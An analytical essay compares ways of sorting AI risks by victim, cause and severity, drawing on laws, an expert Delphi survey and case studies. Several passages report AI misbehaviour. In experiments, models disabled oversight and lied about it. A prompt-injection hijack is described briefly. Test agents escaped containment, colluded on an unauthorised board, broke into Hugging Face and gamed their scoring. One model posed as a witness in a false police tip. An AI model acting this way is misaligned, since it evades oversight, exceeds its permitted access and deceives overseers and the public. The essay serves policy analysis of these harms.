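The best argument for sorting risks by pathway is that it shows who can intervene. Bengio and colleagues break a cyberattack into stages, from choosing a target to exploiting a flaw in its software and then stealing data or destroying systems. Each stage offers a chance to stop the attack. The maker of an AI model can close a suspicious account, a software company can use the same kind of model to find the flaw first, and the target can watch its network for intruders. A list of possible victims, such as hospitals, banks and water companies, would be useful for deciding whom to protect first but not for finding these measures.

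Sorting by pathway also works before there is a victim. In 2025 several AI companies found that they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices to make biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. Nobody had been hurt and the potential victims couldn't be identified, so the best available entry in a scheme organised by victim would have been the life and safety of everyone. Loss of control is a similar case. It is missing from both of the UN advisory body's lists, but Hendrycks et al. and Bengio et al. each gave it a heading.

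Causal labels, however, give almost no information about who bears the harm. The Tigrinya mistranslations would be labelled "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", and so would a trivial chatbot error. The 19% rate of potentially harmful answers to medical questions also doesn't show which patients would be likely to ask those questions, or which would have no doctor to correct the answers.

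Defenders of sorting by cause can fairly reply that a section on one cause can still describe the victims. Under malicious use, for example, Bengio and colleagues report that fake sexual images overwhelmingly target women and girls. That helps a reader of the chapter, but not someone who only counts cases by category. A better reply is that cases can have other labels besides cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also labels incidents in its tracker by affected people and severity of harm. The Repository itself includes neither likelihood nor severity, a gap that a Delphi survey based on its list tries to fill (see the next section).

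### When causes combine

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings more than a year and a half after the Uber crash, and they complicate Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account. The software detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the board named this inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management and weak state oversight among the contributing factors. The crash therefore involved a malfunction, a careless person, a badly run organisation and a competitive market, and a change in any one of the first three might have saved the victim's life.

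Therefore, there are often several correct answers to what would have to change to prevent a harm. This is useful for prevention, since any of them may be worth acting on, but it makes events hard to place in a taxonomy that puts each one in a single category. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack somebody's AI agent, is also hard to place, because the attacker misuses the agent and the agent malfunctions by following the hidden instructions. Bengio and colleagues discuss it in both chapters.

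Zwetsloot and Dafoe let people apply several perspectives to one event, but then nobody can count accidents and structural harms and compare the totals. Another approach is to describe each pathway by several attributes. The Causal Taxonomy uses three, and a 2025 framework by Chin, listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses seven, including intent, competence and reach. Using more attributes captures more of what happened but gives coders more to disagree about.

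Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about risks to humanity's survival, took it to mean that many of the most likely disasters would result from negligence, and so would fall between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" doesn't have to excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was, if anything, the label that suggests nobody in particular did wrong. He seems right about how people talk about products. His point also suggests that labels for how a harm comes about shouldn't be used to assign blame, because a company has reason to prefer the structural explanation.

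### Agents that break rules nobody told them to break

AI agents are the hardest case for these schemes, and an increasingly common one. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) described a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving agents. Its next roundup has a category for AI systems that act on accounts, infrastructure or money. The category covers both attacks and tests, so an agent that a criminal uses to attack a bank can be grouped with one that behaves in unintended ways during its maker's own evaluation.

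Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. It is hard to call this misuse, since the researchers had not asked for sabotage or lies and nobody wanted the result. The behaviour fits the definition of an accident because it was unintended, but "accident" is an odd word for a series of steps that each served the goal. Under the Repository's question about intent, disabling the oversight could plausibly count as intentional, because it was an expected result of pursuing the model's goal, or as unintentional, because it was an unexpected result of the researchers' instructions.

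One reply is that people classifying risks don't need to know what, if anything, goes on inside the system. Bengio and colleagues define deception by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. People classifying risks could treat rule-breaking the same way, by asking what the agent's instructions were, which limits it crossed, and whether anyone had authorised it to cross them. They can often find the answers in logs, which can also help them identify people who can act, such as those who wrote the instructions, set the permissions or trained the model.

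This approach works for a single incident, but the right label may change as incidents accumulate. The first time an agent breaks out of its limits, its maker can plausibly call it an accident. If the maker has seen earlier versions do the same thing in tests and releases the next one with the same weak limits, the agent may behave identically, but the harm now results partly from a decision to accept a known danger. In Critch and Russell's terms, the label changes from "worse than expected" to "wilful indifference".

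## Sorting risks by how bad the harm is

Ranking AI risks by severity might settle which ones to deal with first on a small budget, which sorting them by victim or cause does not. To rank them, people need a measure, such as deaths or dollars, and thresholds that separate serious harms from minor ones. They also need a way to compare unlike harms, because AI can kill people, empty their bank accounts or weaken their courts. Putting those harms on one scale requires deciding how much each counts, and few authors defend their decision.

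### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would suffer). These correspond roughly to extent and severity.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

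Bostrom's third dimension was probability. Other things equal, he considered a risk more serious if it was fairly likely and if people could do a lot to change that likelihood. The last cell holds existential risks, which he defined as risks that would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become.

The grid separates scope from intensity, since people often use "large-scale" harm to mean either. If a driverless car kills one pedestrian, the harm is as small in scope as a single fraud but far more intense.

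The grid doesn't fully rank harms, though. "Endurable" covers both a stolen car and ten years in prison for someone else's crime, and "local" covers both a village and China. The grid also gives no way to decide whether a genocide in one country is worse than a depression that makes everyone in the world poorer. Bostrom later added a column for imperceptible harms, such as one more car in traffic, and a row for harms that reach future generations. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that the original rows concern space and the new one concerns time. A genetic disease that runs in one family, for instance, could go in two rows.

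### Where officials draw the line

The OECD's severity scale for AI incidents contains almost no numbers. Perset and Aranda define an incident as serious if it leads to a death, serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. They define a disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

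One death is enough to rate an incident "serious", so a single suicide gets the same rating as a plane crash that kills 300 people. The top level, "disaster", depends partly on how vulnerable the victims are. A week without electricity might be a disaster on a small island but only a serious incident in a country with spare generators. It makes sense for severity to reflect vulnerability, but this means countries can't compare their disasters by counting deaths.

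American state legislators have used numerical thresholds to define severe harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

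The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

California's definition requires the harm to come from a "single incident", and that requirement matters as much as the numbers. The FBI's figures for AI-related fraud in 2025 came to about $893 million, just short of $1 billion. Even twice that total wouldn't meet the definition, because it would consist of tens of thousands of separate frauds. Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot would also count as separate incidents, even if a court found that one model had contributed to 51 of them.

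### The EU's tiers

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that sorts AI by risk. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page shows its four risk levels as a pyramid, with separate rules for general-purpose models. The dates in the table reflect the EU's July 2026 changes.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudifier" apps | A ban | February 2025; newest bans December 2026 |
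| High risk | Recruitment, credit scoring, medical devices | Testing, transparency and human supervision | December 2027; August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, generated images | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | No specific duties | – |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable language models | Assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents | August 2025 |

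A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Image and text generators already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial. The dates for high-risk systems are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

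The tiers depend on what a system is used for, not on how much harm it has caused. Recruitment software is high-risk even if it has never treated an applicant unfairly. Chatbots are the Council's example of limited risk, although families in several countries blame them for deaths. A company facing a wrongful death suit over its chatbot may therefore have fewer duties for that chatbot than a company whose CV-sorting program works without fault. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* explains to German businesses that the four levels apply only to AI systems and that general-purpose models have their own rules, so the maker of the chatbot's underlying model can have further duties.

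Classifying uses makes sense because regulators want to act before anyone gets hurt, when there is no harm to measure, and companies need to know their duties before they build a product. When the European Commission updates the list of high-risk uses, however, Article 7 of the Act requires it to consider, among other things, the harm a use has already caused, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether it could be reversed. Intensity and the number of people affected are close to Bostrom's two axes, and Article 7 adds reversibility.

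Companies also have some influence over which tier their systems fall into. A provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, as long as it documents the assessment and registers the system. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a "safety component", a part that can make a whole product high-risk. A part now performs a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The European Union excludes parts meant only for convenience or efficiency. A part without a safety purpose can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property, which limits how far a company can lower its product's tier by playing down a part's safety purpose.

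For general-purpose models, the Act presumes systemic risk based on the amount of computing used in training, without measuring use or harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice tells companies to always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Three of these are mainly about sudden disasters. The section on societal harm describes the gaps that remain for slow harm to society.

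### What 272 experts expected by 2030

None of these laws estimates how likely each harm is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the largest attempt to do so. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, experts rated the 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, each rating only the risks they knew about.

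For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how bad they thought the harm would be by late 2030. Each level had a description for ten areas of harm: physical injury, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Some of the descriptions are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
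|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | An authoritarian takeover |
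| 5. Catastrophic | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Democratic collapse worldwide |

The experts did this twice. In the business-as-usual scenario, companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The five with the highest average severity were:

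| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The first and third rows overlap. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers the same abilities, such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, from an AI system with the wrong goals, or from an accident.

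Pragmatic efforts lowered the expected severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, and the chance from AI that pursues its own goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. No risk's chance of catastrophe fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts' comments suggest why some would stay high. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which a technical fix wouldn't change. The risks that fell most had started fairly high, so they had more room to fall, and the study can't show whether the experts thought them easier to reduce.

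The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations are to each risk, and how responsible they are for dealing with it. The responsibility rating combined duty, ability and causal influence.

| Group | Vulnerability (typical median, 1 to 5) | Responsibility (typical median, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by AI who may not use it | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
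| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Not summarised | 4 to 5 |

AI users were about as vulnerable as the affected public, and the panel gave both no more than moderate responsibility, so the people most likely to be hurt are not the ones it expects to prevent the harm. Companies that supply computing power and data were the least vulnerable, scoring about 2 for most risks. Of 14 economic sectors, information, finance and national security were the most exposed.

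That finding is partly true by definition, since a category called "affected stakeholders" is bound to look vulnerable and one for regulators responsible. It still has a practical use. Saeri and colleagues compare AI with aviation and medicines, where passengers and patients also depend on others to keep them safe, but where binding standards and liability give the people in charge a reason to do so. They consider such arrangements for AI "nascent or absent". Competition already discourages developers from delaying a release to make it safer, and it also gives them a motive to lobby regulators, the other responsible party, for weaker rules.

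### What the estimates are worth

The panel wasn't a random sample. Through the two recruitment channels that the researchers could track, they invited 826 experts, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who already worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. Suppose the experts who took part put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and those who didn't would have said 5%. The average for everyone invited would be

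0.2 × 21.5% + 0.8 × 5% ≈ 8%

which is below the 10% mark. Nobody knows what the others would have said. The study's margin of error for that risk (17% to 26%) doesn't help, because it covers only the luck of who was on the panel and not a bias in who volunteers.

Seventy-nine per cent of the panellists who gave a region were from North America or Europe, two people were from Africa, and 68% of the panel were men. The panels for individual risks were much smaller. Only 34 people claimed expertise on environmental harm, compared with 163 on a lack of transparency.

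Experts on a danger also tend to rate it higher than good forecasters do. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. This gap may not justify cutting the Delphi figures sharply, because skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't seem to carry over fully to AI. A 2025 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that both groups had underestimated early AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%.

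A bigger difficulty is that the threshold for "catastrophic" harm is low and unclear. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, yet the scale describes it as "economic collapse". The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after people testing the survey found it too low, because some of the harms already cost more than that in a year. The scale also doesn't specify whether to count losses from one event or over five years. One expert expected biased AI to cost at least $20 billion a year even with pragmatic efforts to reduce the harm. That adds up to at least $100 billion over five years, so steady discrimination in hiring and lending could be rated catastrophic, as would a pandemic that kills a million people.

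Another expert asked what to compare the harm with, and gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. If the alternative is a blood test that those patients' insurance wouldn't pay for, it isn't obvious how many deaths to blame on the formula. The experts had no common rule for choosing the comparison, so two people who expected the same outcomes could have given different answers.

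Averaging the five levels also treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor. An expert who gives 10% to negligible, 10% to minor, 25% to substantial, 35% to severe and 20% to catastrophic has an average of 3.45, close to the scores in the top five. If "severe" meant 10,000 deaths and "catastrophic" a million, the catastrophic part would account for 98% of the expected deaths. False information is in the top five because the panel thought it very likely to do substantial or severe harm, but the panel gave it a much lower chance of catastrophe than it gave dangerous capabilities.

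Readers might also be tempted to combine the 18 risks. If each had an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this because the risks overlap and share causes, so the true figure could be much lower. They also didn't ask for that figure.

The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most established risk frameworks. That is surely right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clear if it is a $100 billion loss, because such frameworks usually apply to one plant or product. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. If all of the world's 440 or so reactors just met that standard, there would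 be about a 20% chance of core damage somewhere within five years. Most such accidents would cost far less than $100 billion, but the 2011 Fukushima accident cost more.

The exact percentages and the order of the top five, whose averages differ by 0.05 points, deserve little weight. The study is better evidence for the rougher conclusions that people who work on these risks take nearly all of them seriously and expect modest precautions to help but not to be enough. Its question was also more useful than the one in the UN's Pulse Check, which was only whether harms would get worse.

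Even within the study, the ranking of risks depended on the question. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth. It came twentieth in the severity ratings, which only people with relevant expertise gave. Weapons and cyberattacks were the top concern, but only 27% of the panel chose them.

### Ten thousand deaths or $10 billion

Suppose a government can prevent only one of two harms. The first is a 1% chance that an AI-designed virus kills a million people. The second is a certain loss of $1,000 for each of ten million people, because a faulty AI system miscalculates their pensions. The expected harms, size multiplied by probability, are:

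0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths

1 × 10,000,000 × $1,000 = $10 billion

To rank them, the government has to put deaths and dollars on the same scale. They tie if preventing one death is worth

$10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million

People should prevent the virus if they value a life at more than that, and fix the pensions if they value it at less. They can't work out how much they should value a life by collecting more data about viruses or pension software.

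A threshold that can be met by either a number of deaths or a sum of money implies a figure of this kind, whether or not anyone intended it. The figure is the sum of money divided by the number of casualties.

| Source of the figures | Casualties | Money | Money per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
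| The virus and the pensions | 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million |
| Delphi scale, start of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Delphi scale, start of "catastrophic" | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The drafters probably chose round numbers without thinking about exchange rates, but the rate affects which harm ranks as worse. At California's rate, the virus is 20 times worse than the pension error, while at the Delphi study's rate for "catastrophic", the pension error is ten times worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and the gap suggests that financial loss could account for a good part of the panel's 10% and 20% figures.

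Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, usually by studying how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million per life saved in 2024, which would rank the virus far above the pensions. Using the same kind of method, *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimated about $6.4 million for rich countries and $107,000 for the poorest. If the million potential victims lived in the poorest countries, the pensions would rank first. Most people would rightly find that repugnant, since poor people value their lives no less but can afford to pay less for safety.

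The totals also don't show who loses the money. Losing $1,000 would annoy a well-paid engineer, but it could be fatal for someone at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, for whom it is nearly a year's income. A severity ranking can correct for this by giving more weight to poor people's losses, but only if somebody has recorded who the victims are.

The result depends as much on the probability of the virus as on the price put on a life. If the chance of the virus is one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, the two harms tie at $10 million per life instead of $1 million. Experts can't reliably tell those two chances apart for an event that has never happened. Some people would reject multiplying probability by harm at all. They might insist on preventing the virus at almost any expense because a society can't recover from some losses, or put the pensioners first because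 they are certain to be hurt.

### How a ranking hides its victims

Ranking risks by severity is most useful for harms that are too bad to learn about by trial and error. Engineers made aeroplanes safer by studying crashes, but nobody would want to learn about engineered viruses by waiting for an outbreak. Incident databases don't help either, because they have thousands of entries for fraud and none for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so ranking risks by number of reports would put engineered viruses last.

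Severity scales often depend too much on how widespread a harm is. In the Delphi scale's column for unequal treatment, apartheid-like conditions are "severe", and only systemic oppression "at global scale" is catastrophic. Discrimination confined to one country therefore can't reach the top level in that column, however badly it hurts its victims. The Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about 800,000 people by the most commonly cited estimate, would fall short of the top level in the column for deaths. Bostrom's grid handles these cases better because it puts genocide in the more severe column despite its local scope. The Delphi scale also has no column for harm to animals or to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the welfare of AI systems out of their charts, and caution against taking its low score to mean that it doesn't matter.

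### Decisive and accumulative risk

Rankings can also overlook harms that are small each time they occur. In *Two types of AI existential risk: decisive and accumulative*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) applies this point to the worst outcomes. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than its makers, and is what most people have in mind when they talk about AI and extinction. An accumulative risk builds up from many lesser harms, such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None of these would threaten humanity alone, but they can make each other worse, and a society weakened by them may collapse after a shock it would once have survived.

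A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of size 100, and a shock of size 60 hits it every decade or two. Now suppose that AI's smaller harms reduce its capacity to cope by 3% a year. After 17 years, the capacity left is

100 × 0.97¹⁷ ≈ 60

and the next ordinary shock is enough to overwhelm it. No single year's 3% would have come near the top of a severity ranking. Afterwards, investigators would probably blame the shock.

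If Kasirzadeh is right, ranking 24 risks one at a time would miss the danger, which lies in how they interact. The remedies would also differ. Close supervision of a few laboratories may prevent a decisive catastrophe, but it does little about harms from thousands of ordinary products, which would require people to monitor many sectors and compare what they find. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related path with no final shock, in which people slowly lose influence as governments and companies stop needing their work.

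The model assumes that losses build up faster than people repair them, which is the point in dispute. Societies respond to harm by passing laws, changing habits and patching software, and if they restored 3% a year, the capacity would never fall. Under Bostrom's definition, a collapse also has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. Kasirzadeh needs to explain why this collapse would be different, and the most plausible reason is that AI systems or the few people who control them could prevent a recovery.

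The idea could also be used to call any harm existential, unless its supporters specify in advance which losses they expect to interact and what measurements would show the interaction. But even without any claim about extinction, adding up a harm over years and across victims can completely change its rank, as with the $20 billion a year from biased AI.

### Does catastrophe crowd out the present?

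In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It expressed the common complaint that when politicians and journalists spend their limited time on superintelligence, they have less for people whom software has already wrongly accused or refused a job. Some critics add that talk of doom benefits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from their current conduct.

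Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

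This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But it covers only what people say just after reading headlines, and people can worry about a new risk without worrying less about others. Institutions have fixed budgets, and the evidence that some risks crowd out others is stronger for them. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, particularly to security, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in a similar way between its first and second editions.

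The EU's timetable also puts systemic risk first. Duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Most duties for software that screens job applicants or decides on welfare won't apply until December 2027. The EU says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, a reason unrelated to superintelligence, and National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the delay for a broad pause. The amendments that postponed those duties also banned AI that makes fake intimate images of real people, which is a present harm.

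California's laws suggest that one legislature can do both. Within about two weeks in autumn 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 and a law that requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some measures also serve both purposes. Requiring companies to report incidents, for example, can reveal a model that evades its controls as well as one that gives dangerous medical advice.

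Concern about catastrophic risks therefore seems to crowd out attention to present harms in some institutions with a fixed staff and a narrow mandate, but not in public opinion. Present harms can also lose official attention for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, as when the White House told NIST in 2025 to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

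## The same incidents sorted by victim, cause and severity

In July 2026, AI agents that two companies were testing interfered with other organisations' computer systems. Neither incident did much lasting damage, but both alarmed officials. They are useful for comparing the three ways of sorting because the victims suffered little, the cause was worrying, and people disagreed about the severity. The comparison also includes four harms from earlier sections: deaths linked to chatbots, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the narrowing of research topics, and data centres' use of electricity.

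### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public broadcaster KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests.

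OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

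California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

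The nuisance claim concerns harm to the public as well as to one company. In California a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. The best-known victim of the break-in is one company, so the state argues that unsafe testing also endangers other businesses, public institutions and internet users. The state relies partly on OpenAI's own statement that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of those cases were cyberattacks.

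The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Even if each of the 700 agents counted as a separate violation, the total would be only $3.5 million. The state's other demands matter far more to OpenAI. The state wants a court to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

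KQED reports that the break-in fell outside California's SB 53, which generally requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. Bonta sued under older laws that don't mention AI.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect.

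Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip was marked as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It described the real-world impact as minimal. The police called the delay unacceptable and objected to an AI system posing as a person who knew something about a killing. These judgements are compatible, because Anthropic was rating the harm that occurred, while the police were also considering the harm a more convincing tip could have done.

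The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine days to report it. A notification deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident, as the EU's deadlines do, could have shortened only the nine-day delay. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring to notice the tip sooner.

### Six cases in one table

Each table cell gives a label, then the office, law or remedy that the label suggests. The severity grades come from the OECD and run from hazard (including near misses) to disaster.

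| Case | Who was harmed | How it came about | How bad it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | A company: a claim for its losses | Malfunction: OpenAI's containment and monitoring of agents | Incident, and a hazard for what could have followed: an inquiry into near misses |
| False police tip | A police department, slightly: notification and an apology | Malfunction: Anthropic's instructions and its models' internet access | Hazard: a near-miss report, if anyone requires one |
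| Chatbot-related deaths | Individuals: lawsuits by families | Mostly malfunction: how the maker designs and tests the model | Serious incident: a report to a regulator |
| Dutch benefits affair | Individuals and groups: compensation, discrimination law | Malfunction combined with officials' decisions: the tax authority's model and rules | Serious incident, perhaps a disaster: a parliamentary inquiry |
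| Narrowing research topics | Society: public research funders | Combined effect of ordinary uses: funders, journals and makers of research tools | No grade, because there is no event |
| Data-centre electricity | Ecosystem: environmental regulators | Combined effect of ordinary uses: energy policy and more efficient computing | No grade for the total |

The two July incidents show why it is useful to sort by cause. Sorting by victim would place them far apart, because one affected a software platform and the other a police department. In both cases, a company gave agents a task without reliably controlling what they could reach, so better isolation could have prevented both. After reviewing its own cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

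An official who worked only from a list of victims would probably leave Hugging Face to recover its own costs, as after any other burglary, and miss the main reason for concern, which is that agents acting together could do the same to a hospital. Sorting by cause would put the break-in near the top, but it wouldn't settle who should pay for the clean-up. California's lawsuit may not settle that either, because civil penalties go to public funds.

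The severity of the break-in depends on whether near misses count. Nobody died, and the victim itself stopped the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigators to ask whether agents in such incidents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their findings on this question wouldn't change the grade on a scale that measures only completed harm.

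State officials described the same event in different terms. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) presents it as a massive data breach. The Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition that called OpenAI's conduct an imminent risk of substantial harm to its members' states. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the number of states in that coalition at 15. Attorneys general have established laws and procedures for handling data breaches. A risk to a whole state is closer to what people fear about AI, but it is much harder to prove in court.

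The cause is also disputed. OpenAI presents the break-in as an example of an industry-wide technical problem, while Bonta calls it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. More than 80 earlier or similar losses of control would favour Bonta's account if many of them happened before the break-in and OpenAI changed little in response, but the total alone doesn't establish that.

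In the chatbot deaths, the victim and the severity are easy to identify. Sorting by either draws attention to the individual family, which then has to prove what caused one death. Sorting by cause draws attention to the model's design, where one change affects every user, including those who would never sue, but it provides no compensation for the deaths.

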